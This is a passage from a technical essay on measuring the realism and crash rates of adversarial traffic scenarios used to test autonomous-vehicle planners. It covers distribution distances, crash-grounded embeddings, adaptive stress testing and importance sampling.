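Suppose a scene has ten vehicles, and one of them accelerates 8 m/s² harder than a real car would in 5% of its frames. In an eight-second scene with ten frames per second, that is four frames, or 0.4 s. If everything else matches the recording and the errors all have the same direction, the pooled Wasserstein distance is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 8 \text{ m/s}^2 = 0.04 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

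The distance would be the same if all ten vehicles accelerated 0.04 m/s² harder than recorded ones throughout, a difference nobody would notice. The result depends heavily on which frames are compared.

| Values compared | Share affected | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| All ten vehicles, 8 s | 0.5% | 0.04 m/s² |
| Adversary and ego vehicle, 8 s | 2.5% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Adversary only, 8 s | 5% | 0.4 m/s² |
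| Adversary only, the 2 s around the error | 20% | 1.6 m/s² |
| Adversary's peak acceleration only | 100% | up to 8 m/s² |

The Jensen–Shannon distance is diluted in the same way. If the erroneous values fall in bins that are empty in the recorded data, the distance is about 0.04 for all ten vehicles together and 0.13 for the adversary alone, out of a maximum of 0.83. It would be no lower for an error of 5 m/s² that also fell in an empty bin.

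The average also understates the difference between a sudden and a gradual lane change. If the recorded car stays in its lane, the Wasserstein distance on sideways acceleration over eight seconds is at least 1.2 m/s² for the 1.5 s cut-in and 0.44 m/s² for a 4 s lane change. The first figure is only 2.7 times the second, although the cut-in needs seven times the peak acceleration. The gradual lane change lasts longer, which partly makes up for its lower peak in the average.

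### Collision rates and distance from recorded driving

Rowe and colleagues compare CAT with CtRL-Sim. In CtRL-Sim, a negative tilt makes the adversary more dangerous and a positive tilt makes it more careful. They average the Jensen–Shannon distance over speed, turning rate, acceleration and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

| Adversary | Tilt | Hit the planner | Distance from recorded motion (×10⁻²) |
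|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | – | 61.4% | 18.7 |
| CtRL-Sim, further trained on CAT scenarios | −10 | 33.8% | 17.4 |
| CtRL-Sim, further trained on CAT scenarios | +10 | 18.5% | 12.6 |
| CtRL-Sim, base model | −10 | 10.0% | 10.8 |
| CtRL-Sim, base model | +10 | 8.7% | 10.3 |

Scenarios tend to resemble recorded driving less as the collision rate rises, but the two do not change in constant proportion. At a tilt of −10, the further training raises the collision rate by 23.8 percentage points and the distance from recorded driving by 6.6. CAT's collision rate is another 27.6 points higher, but its distance is only 1.3 greater, about twice the standard deviation across CtRL-Sim's five training runs. On this evidence alone, one could call CAT the better generator. Rowe and colleagues also base their claim that CtRL-Sim is more realistic on its lower collision speeds, an adversary that reacts, and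 viewers' ratings.

A separate test by Rowe and colleagues shows that even replayed recordings do not score a distance of zero. They converted recorded motion into accelerations and steering angles and ran these through their simulator, with up to eight vehicles per scene. The result was a distance of 7.6 from the original recording. Speed differed very little (0.1), but turning rate scored 11.5 and acceleration 17.4, presumably because the simulator introduces small corrections at every step. CTG++, a diffusion model that generated its own traffic, scored 7.4, slightly closer to the recording than the replay was. The test used different scenes and vehicles from the adversarial one, so 7.6 cannot simply be subtracted from the scores in the table, but some of the base model's 10.8 probably comes from the simulator too.

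AnchorDrive (2026) uses a different score, the average of one Wasserstein distance for speed and one for acceleration. Jiang and colleagues pool the ego vehicle's data with the adversary's to compute these distances. They also remove two components in turn: the second language model, which checks each plan, and the diffusion model, which regenerates the motion.

| Generator | Collision rate | Wasserstein distance | Collisions with third vehicles | Off-road rate |
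|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMscenario | 0.83 | 7.64 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| LD-Scene | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| AnchorDrive without checking or regeneration | 0.85 | 2.18 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| AnchorDrive without regeneration | 0.91 | 2.43 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| AnchorDrive, complete | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Checking the plans made the adversary and ego vehicle hit fewer third vehicles and leave the road less often, but it moved their speeds and accelerations further from the recorded ones. So a change can improve one common sign of realism while worsening another. Regeneration then halved the distance from the recorded speeds and accelerations. The complete system has about the same collision rate as the version with neither component, and half the distance.

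The average of speed and acceleration is hard to interpret. A value of 1.15 could mean that the adversary drove 4.6 m/s slower than recorded cars throughout while everything else matched, or that the speeds matched and the accelerations were far off. AnchorDrive's vehicle model defines acceleration as the rate at which speed changes. If the score uses the same definition, a sudden cut-in at constant speed barely affects it.

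Liu and colleagues tested four generators on the same logged scenes and found no trade-off between collision rate and resemblance to recorded driving when comparing methods. Bayesian optimisation, a black-box search, made the planner collide in 1.1% of scenarios and scored 0.83 on speed and 0.61 on acceleration, where lower scores mean closer resemblance. AdvSim reached 3.7% with scores of 0.65 and 0.49, and STRIVE 4.3% with 0.21 and 0.17. Their own generator reached 7.8% with 0.17 and 0.18. It can add vehicles and obstacles to a scene as well as alter existing ones, so it does not have to rely on the cars already there to cause a crash. A weak search can evidently produce strange motion and few collisions, and a better one can improve on both. Within one generator, however, strengthening the attack still tends to reduce resemblance.

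### Comparing the adversary with the driver it replaced

SEAL's evaluation scores only the adversary, so other vehicles do not dilute the result. Stoler and colleagues build histograms of the adversary's turning (yaw) rate, its acceleration and the rate at which it leaves the road. They compute the Wasserstein distance between each histogram and the corresponding one for the driver the adversary replaced, then average the three distances. One of their baselines is GOOSE, a reinforcement-learning generator that bends the recorded path by moving the control points of a curve.

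| Scenes | Yaw rate | Acceleration | Off-road rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| SEAL | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.049 | 0.108 |
| CAT | 0.123 | 0.305 | 0.074 | 0.167 |
| GOOSE | 0.124 | 0.601 | 0.482 | 0.401 |

Stoler and colleagues report this as a 35.3% improvement of SEAL over CAT. But unmodified scenes score 0.056, presumably because of the simulator and the way it computes the rates. Measured from that baseline, SEAL departs from recorded driving about half as far as CAT does. Acceleration accounts for about 85% of the difference between SEAL and CAT.

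The yaw rate barely distinguishes generated scenes from unmodified ones, even though it is the component that should register a swerve at constant speed. Unmodified scenes score 0.120, and GOOSE, the worst generator, scores 0.124. In the sudden cut-in, the adversary's yaw rate reaches 36° per second or more, far higher than in a normal lane change, but the turn lasts only 1.5 s, so the baseline of 0.120 can easily mask it.

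Stoler and colleagues also compare the crashes themselves, which avoids dilution over time. The average relative speed at contact was 2.95 m/s for SEAL, 4.14 m/s for CAT and 4.74 m/s for GOOSE. It was 2.85 m/s in unmodified scenes, where the tested ego vehicles sometimes crashed without any attack. SEAL's crashes resemble these most, although crashes by simulated ego vehicles are a poor substitute for real ones.

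### Why ordinary driving can be the wrong reference

All the scores so far measure distance from traffic in which almost nobody crashed. Suppose that in a set of real crashes the other driver brakes at 7 m/s² for one second out of eight, and that drivers in the log never brake that hard. A generator that reproduced those crashes exactly would have a Wasserstein distance in acceleration of about 0.9 m/s² from the log. If its adversaries instead drifted into the ego vehicle at constant speed, that distance would be close to zero. A large distance, like a low likelihood, can mean either that an adversary drives unlike any human or that it drives as people do just before a crash.

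The obvious remedy is to compare generated scenarios with real crashes. *RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding; Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses real crashes, but to choose the adversary's behaviour rather than to score the resulting scenarios.

### Extracting crashes from surveillance video

The crashes come from TADS, a collection of about 1,000 road accident videos from fixed surveillance cameras. The videos don't include the vehicles' trajectories, so Stoler and colleagues reconstructed these with existing vision software. One program detects the vehicles, another outlines them, and a third tracks them from frame to frame. Others estimate how far each pixel is from the camera and fit a three-dimensional box to each vehicle. The researchers then smoothed the sequence of boxes to get each vehicle's path.

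The researchers discarded videos in which the software worked badly, too little happened before the incident, or the collision was unavoidable. This left about 144 crash scenarios with 385 vehicle trajectories. They labelled 155 of the vehicles by hand as aggressors, 162 as recipients and 68 as bystanders. They also labelled what each vehicle did and whether this made the situation safer or more dangerous. Some vehicles have several such labels.

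| Manoeuvre | Safe | Neutral | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 83 |
| Brake | 142 | 7 | 14 |
| Swerve | 86 | 5 | 20 |
| Speed up or reverse | 6 | – | – |

Of the 117 unsafe labels, 83 describe a driver or rider who did nothing, while more than half of all the labels describe someone making the situation safer. In one example, a bike fails to react while a vehicle approaching from the left brakes to reduce the severity of the collision. Someone who fails to react may keep ordinary speeds and accelerations until impact, so comparison with ordinary logs would mainly penalise people who brake or swerve to avoid or soften the crash. Unlike both groups, a typical adversary steers towards the ego vehicle.

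### An embedding for unsafe behaviour

Stoler and colleagues had too few crashes to train a model on them alone, so they began with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large log of everyday driving. An encoder adapted from a motion predictor takes the complete trajectories of a vehicle and the vehicles around it, and outputs 256 numbers. A decoder is trained to reproduce that vehicle's trajectory from these numbers. The encoder is not given the map, because reliable maps for the crash videos may not exist.

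The next step requires safety labels for everyday driving. For each vehicle, the software computes a risk score from indicators such as time to collision. It then computes the same score for an imagined version in which the vehicle continues in its lane at constant speed. With $d$ for the actual score minus the imagined one, the label is

$$\text{safe if } d < -\delta, \qquad \text{neutral if } |d| \le \delta, \qquad \text{unsafe if } d > \delta.$$

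Stoler and colleagues chose $\delta$ so that the three classes are about equally large. Roughly a third of ordinary driving therefore counts as unsafe.

A further layer reduces the 256 numbers to a vector $v$ of 16 numbers with length 1. This is the embedding. Contrastive training pulls vectors with the same label together and pushes the others apart. Within a batch of vehicles, write $c_{ij}$ for the dot product of the vectors of vehicles $i$ and $j$, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Each pair gets a weight, and one part of the loss uses the weights of pairs with the same label:

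$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{p \in P_i} \log w_{ip},$$

where $P_i$ is the set of vehicles with the same label as vehicle $i$. Since $\tau = 0.05$, a similarity higher by 0.1 makes a pair's weight $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times larger relative to the others. A second part of the loss does the same with the centre of each class in place of individual vehicles.

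Stoler and colleagues use the crashes only at this stage. They freeze the encoder and train a small adapter on the 385 hand-labelled trajectories, using the contrastive loss. When they retrained the whole model instead, it memorised the crashes. The adapter adds a correction to the embedding through two matrices with about 4,350 parameters in total.

"Unsafe" means different things in the two stages. Under the formula, a driver who carries on has a $d$ close to zero and counts as neutral, but carrying on is the most common unsafe behaviour in the crash videos. The adapter has to reconcile the two definitions using only the 385 crash trajectories.

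### Choosing the adversary by distance to unsafe behaviour

RCG replaces the scoring rule in CAT or SEAL and leaves the rest of the generator as it was. From the motion predictor's 32 candidate paths, RCG first keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's paths in up to five earlier runs. It inserts each of the six into those runs, computes the embedding $v_i^{(k)}$ of path $i$ in run $k$, and averages the distance to known unsafe behaviour over the $K$ runs:

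$$d_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{dist}\big(v_i^{(k)}, V_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Here "dist" is the mean distance to the nearest 8 unsafe embeddings when RCG works with SEAL, and to the nearest 15 when it works with CAT. The adversary takes the path with the lowest $d_i$. Crash data thus influence only the choice among the six most threatening paths. If the first step keeps a sudden cut-in and drops a gradual lane change, the second step cannot restore the lane change.

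Stoler and colleagues describe $V_{\text{unsafe}}$ as the embeddings of all "unsafe" base scenarios, and elsewhere they use "base scenario" to mean a logged scene that the generator modifies. The nearest neighbours therefore appear to be risky moments from everyday driving. Crashes influenced the embedding space, but the adversary's path need not be close to any actual crash.

The embedding space has only weak structure. A linear classifier predicted the three labels from the embedding with 46.8% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal classes. Without the crash data, its accuracy was 46.5%. The crash data had a clearer effect on how compact and separate the groups within each class were.

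### What RCG changed

Stoler and colleagues scored the adversaries as in SEAL's evaluation, but without the off-road component. The success rate is the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle reached its goal, so a stronger attack lowers it.

| Scenes | Ego vehicle's success rate | Yaw rate distance | Acceleration distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 55.5% | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| GOOSE | 42.1% | 0.138 | 0.617 |
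| CAT | 32.1% | 0.136 | 0.291 |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.135 | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.135 | 0.117 |

Yaw rate again does not distinguish the methods. In acceleration, RCG brought SEAL's adversaries 27% closer to recorded driving and CAT's 3% closer. The gain for CAT, 0.010, is smaller than the difference between the two studies' figures for plain CAT (0.305 and 0.291), so it may well be noise.

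Both attacks also became weaker, since the ego vehicle succeeded six to seven percentage points more often. SEAL's improvement may therefore come from better-chosen behaviour or from the weaker attack. To find out which, one could weaken SEAL another way until the ego vehicle succeeds in 39% of scenes, then compare the distances.

More fundamentally, these distances still use the original driver in the log as the reference, so they cannot show whether RCG's adversaries behave more like people in crashes. Stoler and colleagues call the distances a rough proxy for low-level realism and cite the kinds of collision as evidence instead. In matched scenes, SEAL with RCG produced more near misses and glancing impacts than SEAL alone, and fewer side-on and in-line collisions. The researchers consider this closer to the crash videos, in which people often act to reduce the impact. RCG also produced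 more collisions initiated by the ego vehicle, but in this test that vehicle replayed its recorded path and could not react.

They stopped penalising adversaries for leaving the road because this is common in real crashes, including those in their videos. A strict penalty would reject some realistic scenarios, but dropping the component favours generators whose adversaries drive off the road far more often than people in crashes do. In SEAL's evaluation, GOOSE scored 0.482 on this component and SEAL scored 0.049. Comparing the adversaries' off-road rate with the rate in real crashes would keep this information, but it would require maps of the places in the videos.

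### Weaknesses of the crash sample

The crash trajectories are estimates from a single camera. Errors in estimated depth make their speeds and accelerations unreliable, and smoothing flattens the hard braking and abrupt steering that occur just before a crash. The trajectories are therefore more useful for showing who braked, swerved or did nothing than as a reference for acceleration, and they are unsuitable for setting a limit on plausible jerk.

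The hand labels depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In another example scene, a car cuts in front of a second, which swerves and forces a third to swerve and brake. Stoler and colleagues label both the first and second cars unsafe. Someone else might call the second driver's swerve a reasonable reaction.

The sample is also small and selective, with roughly one in seven of the available videos and only accidents recorded by surveillance cameras. Leaving out unavoidable collisions makes sense for building useful tests, but it biases the sample as a reference for plausibility. A recording of the sudden cut-in, with one second to impact, might have been discarded. A generated scenario that reproduced it could then be far from every crash in the sample, even though people do cause such crashes.

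### Reconstructed crashes and crash typologies

Investigators can also reconstruct a crash from reports and physical evidence, which gives approximate paths and speeds even when no camera was present. But they infer much of the motion before impact with a vehicle model, so the smoothness of that motion partly reflects the model. Stoler and colleagues note that building test scenarios by hand from accident patterns takes a lot of effort and covers only a few types of scenario.

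An official pre-crash typology sorts reported crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before the crash, such as changing lanes or turning across traffic. It can cover far more crashes than a set of videos, but it generally contains categories and counts instead of trajectories. A tester could sort generated crashes into the same categories and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and reported proportions. A large value would mean that the generator produces some crash types more often than they occur in the reported crashes. It would not make any single scenario implausible, since a test set may deliberately contain more cut-ins than real traffic does.

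Impact speed and angle allow a finer comparison. In *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024) describe each generated crash by features such as these and group similar crashes, so that a few representative ones can serve as tests. They note that such groups typically come from databases of real or synthetic crashes. Their own crashes are synthetic. They start from collision-free recordings and alter the weights of a motion predictor, within limits meant to keep its behaviour realistic, until the adversary hits someone. Sorting real crashes into the same groups would show which generated groups have no real counterpart.

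Even then, the comparison would be more about the impact than the driving that led to it. The sudden cut-in and a gradual lane change that ends in the same contact would fall into the same category of a typology. If the speeds and angle matched, they would also fall into the same group of impacts.

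## How often the failure would arise in real traffic

Exposure is how often a situation arises in real driving, per encounter, per mile or per hour. Likelihoods and distances from recorded driving have no such unit, so a developer cannot turn them into a crash rate. With exposure, the calculation is simple. Suppose that a car meets a slower vehicle in the next lane once every two miles, that one in 10,000 of these encounters leads to the sudden cut-in, and that the planner crashes in 40% of the cut-ins. With these invented numbers, the planner crashes

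$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.4 = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

times per mile, or once in 50,000 miles. A low exposure does not excuse a planner fault, but it limits how many crashes the fault would cause.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 15.7 from the earlier example could not replace any of these factors. It comes from the density at one exact position, while exposure refers to a set of motions, such as all cut-ins that leave a gap of less than 10 m at a closing speed above 10 m/s. A tester could integrate the density over that set, but the resulting probability would be conditional on the scene, so the tester would also need to know how often such scenes occur.

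Exposure depends partly on how the planner drives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, count avoiding long periods in another vehicle's blind spot as safe behaviour, because this reduces the number of cut-ins. A test that starts every run just before the cut-in can't measure that reduction.

### The most likely path to a failure

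Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses probability to choose among failures, without estimating a rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, model the environment as a series of random disturbances $x_t$, such as wind or the actions of other road users. Each disturbance has a probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ in the current state $s_t$. AST looks for the most likely series that ends in a set $E$ of failure states:

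$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among failures the total reward is highest for the most likely path.

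Suppose a run has 15 steps and each ordinary move has a probability of 0.9. A cut-in that needs one move of probability 1 in 10,000 and 14 ordinary moves has a total log-probability of −10.7. A slow drift into the ego vehicle's lane that needs five moves of probability 0.05 and ten ordinary moves has a total of −16.0. If both end in a crash, the agent prefers the cut-in because it is about 200 times more likely.

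The failure reward $R_E$ must be large enough for the agent to prefer a crash to a near miss. Fifteen ordinary moves that end with a miss distance of 2 earn −3.6, which is more than the cut-in earns unless $R_E$ exceeds about 7. Lee and colleagues want failure to come first and probability second, so AST has no equivalent of the limit $\varepsilon$ on implausibility. If only absurd behaviour makes the planner crash, AST returns the least absurd example.

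AST outputs a single path that the tester can replay. Lee and colleagues used it to find near mid-air collisions with prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system. They also extended it to look for the most likely path on which one system fails and a baseline does not, which helps check whether a new software version has introduced a weakness.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies AST to road traffic. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm Lee and colleagues used. So AST returns the most likely failure its search has found, and a more likely one may exist.

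Even the true maximum probability of any single failure is a poor guide to the total probability of failure. Suppose that a planner's most likely failure has a probability of 1 in a million, and that it also fails in 10,000 variants of a merging manoeuvre, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Together the variants have a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the developer fixes the first failure, the maximum falls by a factor of 100, but the total falls by only about 1%.

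Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report two further weaknesses of AST, which in practice tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly. They built knowledge about driving into the search and found a wider range of failures.

### Importance sampling

A tester can estimate the overall crash rate by simulating natural traffic and counting the crashes, but almost all of the runs would be uneventful. Importance sampling instead draws encounters from a distribution in which dangerous ones are more common, then corrects for the difference.

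Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of an encounter $x$, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $P(A \mid x)$ the probability that the planner crashes in it. Then

$$P(A) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\, p(x) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x).$$

The last sum is an average over encounters drawn from $q$. The tester can therefore run $n$ such encounters and compute

$$\hat P(A) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

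Each crash counts as $p/q$ crashes. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is above zero for every encounter that can occur naturally and end in a crash.

In the example, the cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 encounters. Suppose the test raises it to 0.5. About 500 of 1,000 test encounters then contain the cut-in, and the planner crashes in 40% of those, or about 200. The raw rate of cut-in crashes is therefore 0.2 per encounter. But each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so together they count as 0.04 crashes. The weighted rate is 4 in 100,000 encounters, with a standard error of about 6% of the estimate. Testing in natural traffic would take about six million encounters to reach the same precision.

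The raw rate depends on the tester's choice of $q$. At $q = 0.9$ it would be 0.36, while the weighted rate would stay the same.

The 500 encounters without a cut-in each have a weight of almost 2, because they are about half as common in the test as in real traffic. If the planner crashed in one of them, that crash would add about 2 in 1,000 to the estimate, roughly fifty times as much as all 200 cut-in crashes together.

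The correction is only as accurate as $p$. If the cut-in really occurs in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the correct weight is 0.002 and the correct rate is 4 in 10,000, so a tenfold error in $p$ produces a tenfold error in the estimate. The test results would not reveal this error, because the planner crashes in about 200 runs either way. Increasing the number of test encounters to a million would reduce the standard error to 0.2% of the estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong by a factor of ten.

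### Altering a few manoeuvres in natural traffic

A longer drive involves many decisions by many road users, and the weight of a run is the product of $p/q$ over all the decisions the test alters. Suppose each altered decision has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight of a run is 1 for any number of decisions, but the average squared weight is about 3 after five decisions and about five billion after 100. A few runs with enormous weights therefore determine the result.

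Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by altering very few decisions. They first built a model of natural highway traffic from recordings made in Michigan in daylight on dry roads, which contain 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. Once a second, each simulated vehicle either changes lanes to the left or right or takes one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The probability of each action is its share of the recorded actions in similar situations. The traffic flows continuously, so the simulation also determines how often each situation arises.

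Every second, the software rates each possible action $u$ of each nearby vehicle by its criticality,

$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s)\; P(\text{crash} \mid s, u).$$

The first factor is the natural probability of the action. The second is an estimate based on a stand-in for the planner, which consists of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a rule for changing lanes. The vehicle with the highest total criticality $C(s)$ becomes the adversary for that second, and its action comes from the distribution

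$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, P(u \mid s) + (1 - \varepsilon)\, \frac{V(u \mid s)}{C(s)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of natural behaviour, not a limit on implausibility. All other vehicles drive naturally. CAT also multiplies a path's probability by its danger, but it does not record the ratio by which it raises the selected path's probability. Feng and colleagues record this ratio and use it as the weight.

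Since $q$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon P$, the weight of one decision is at most $1/\varepsilon$, which is 2 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A poor stand-in makes the test slower but does not bias the result.

Feng and colleagues tested two planners in 400 m runs. The test altered only 5 to 7 manoeuvres per mile, or 1.5% to 1.7% of those near the ego vehicle. The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the accident rate to within 30%.

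| Planner | Miles per accident | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1,540,000 | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,100 |

The second planner had 0.046 accidents per run in altered traffic. Its accident rate in natural traffic corresponds to about 1.6 accidents in ten million runs, so the rate in altered traffic was almost 300,000 times too high.

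The weighted rates of five types of accident agreed with those from unaltered simulated traffic. This confirms that the weighting works, but not that the accident rates are right for real roads, because both simulations use the same model of natural driving.

In 2023, Feng and other researchers introduced dense reinforcement learning, a more efficient way to train the adversarial vehicles. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the method removes the long periods in which everybody drives as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. In their argument about rare events, Liu and Feng say the uneventful periods only add noise to the training. The developers say the method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. But dense learning only improves the choice of $q$. The weights still require $p$, and errors in $p$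 affect the estimate as much as before.

### A crash rate calibrated to human crashes

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a crash-rate test that uses the same weighting, and the two-part study of 2026 develops it further. In Part I, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural driving may produce dangerous events at the wrong rate, so they add human error. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses lead to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts.

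They then calibrate the probabilities of the various errors to crash statistics. Let $R_k$ be the real frequency of crash type $k$, $A_{k,i}$ the contribution of error $i$ to it in the simulation, and $I_i$ a factor that scales the probability of that error. The calibration solves

$$\min_{I} \sum_k \Big| \sum_i A_{k,i} I_i - R_k \Big|, \qquad 0.5 \le I_i \le 2.$$

This assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes, which is only approximately true, and only for small changes. Liu and colleagues therefore rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the calibration.

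*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports crash rates for simulated human drivers and for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data. Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, and its estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The system received the true positions of all vehicles, so this figure excludes crashes caused by faulty perception.

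In another part of the assessment, Autoware passed all 36 cut-in tests without a collision. Liu and colleagues chose these tests to cover a range of gaps and speeds, with more where the risk is high, and did not weight them by frequency. The tests show whether the planner can handle cut-ins of this kind, but not how often it would crash in real traffic.

Crash records can also directly influence how simulated road users behave. CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), retrieves real crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic.

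### When the natural probability is uncertain

The main objection to these estimates is that $p$ is least certain for rare behaviour, where the test departs most from natural traffic and relies most on the weights. Suppose a log contains 10,000 encounters and one sudden cut-in. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of the cut-in runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, and the estimated crash rate is uncertain by the same factor of more than 200. To know the probability to within 20%, the tester would need about 100 such cut-ins, which would take about a million encounters.

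A model can fill gaps in the data by assuming a distribution, but the result can depend heavily on that assumption. In the earlier example of a learned density, a somewhat wider lane-change component made the cut-in more than 600 times as likely, which would raise the estimated crash rate by the same factor. Errors also multiply over successive decisions. If a crash requires five unusual decisions and the model understates the probability of each by a factor of 1.5, the weight is too low by a factor of 7.6.

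Feng and colleagues estimate the probability of each action in a given situation by counting how often it was recorded, instead of assuming a distribution. They treat an action as impossible in a situation if it never occurs there in the data. None of their simulated drivers can brake harder than 4 m/s², so the estimate leaves out any crash that requires harder braking.

Their model can also overestimate how often a planner would fail. It completes every lane change within one second, which no real car has the grip to do. The lane changes may occur at a realistic rate, but a planner that crashes after one of them might have avoided the crash if the lane change had been slower.

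Rule-based traffic models are no better as a source of $p$. Rahmani and colleagues note that these models have difficulty reproducing how much individual drivers vary. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, versions of IDM produced unnatural speeds and gaps even in ordinary traffic.

One reply to the objection is to calibrate the model against crash statistics, as Liu and colleagues do. This corrects the overall frequency of human crashes, which is how often dangerous situations arise multiplied by how often human drivers fail to escape them. But different combinations of these two rates can produce the same crash frequency, as these two invented models show.

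| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut-ins per encounter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share in which a human driver crashes | 1% | 0.1% |
| Human crashes per encounter | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Share in which the planner crashes | 40% | 40% |
| Planner crashes per encounter | 4 in 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

Both models match the crash statistics perfectly, yet their estimates for the planner differ tenfold. The agreement between 2.93 and 3.00 crashes per million miles is therefore limited evidence for the model, especially as the calibration is meant to reproduce real crash frequencies. Counting near misses as well as crashes would help to distinguish the two models.

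Another reply is to replace the single value of $p$ with an upper bound. If an event does not occur in $n$ miles of recorded driving, its rate is below about $3/n$ per mile with 95% confidence. The tester can treat all behaviour that the model leaves out as one such event and assume that it always causes a crash. A log the size of nuPlan, estimated earlier at 26,000 miles, then gives a bound of about 1.2 crashes per 10,000 miles, almost 40 times the human crash rate in Michigan. To bring the bound down to the human rate, the tester would need a million recorded miles with no manoeuvre outside the model.

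Larger logs reduce the uncertainty, but developers can use only part of them for any one situation. Feng and colleagues took their data from two programmes, one of which covers 34.9 million miles of travel. After they selected suitable highway driving from both, they had about 14,000 lane changes, which they then had to group by the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles.

How much these errors matter depends on the planner. If Autoware crashes every 330 miles, the situations in which it crashes must arise at least that often. A log of 26,000 miles would contain about 80 of them, enough for a reasonable estimate of their frequency. A planner as safe as a human driver may crash only in situations that such a log does not contain.

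Comparisons between planners are more robust, but only if the planners fail in the same situations. If two planners crash only in sudden cut-ins, an error in $p$ changes both crash rates by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But suppose planner A crashes in 40% of sudden cut-ins, and planner B crashes in 10% of cases where the car ahead brakes hard. Hard braking happens in 1 of 5,000 encounters. If the probability of a cut-in is 1 in 10,000, A has 4 crashes per 100,000 encounters and B has 2, so B appears twice as safe. If cut-ins are really ten times rarer, A has only 0.4 crashes per 100,000 encounters and is five times as safe as B.

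## Whether the collision could have been avoided

A collision is avoidable if a specified reference driver, taking over the ego vehicle at a specified moment, could have prevented it. The moment matters because nearly every crash is avoidable if the driver takes over a minute earlier, and none is avoidable a millisecond before impact. The choice of driver also matters, since one who reacts instantly can escape situations in which an attentive human would crash.

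Testers use three kinds of reference driver. An ideal driver reacts at once and is limited only by the car and the road. A competent human pays attention but needs time to react. The planner under test can also serve as its own reference. If it crashes at every setting its developer tries, the collision is unavoidable for that planner, even if another driver would have escaped easily. In most of the head-on collisions that STRIVE generated, Rempe and colleagues' rule-based planner, which cannot change lanes, crashed at every setting they tried.

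### The cut-in with two different drivers

As long as the adversary in the example holds its speed, the ego vehicle only has to lose the speed difference. With closing speed $v$, reaction delay $\rho$ and braking $b$, it needs a gap of

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

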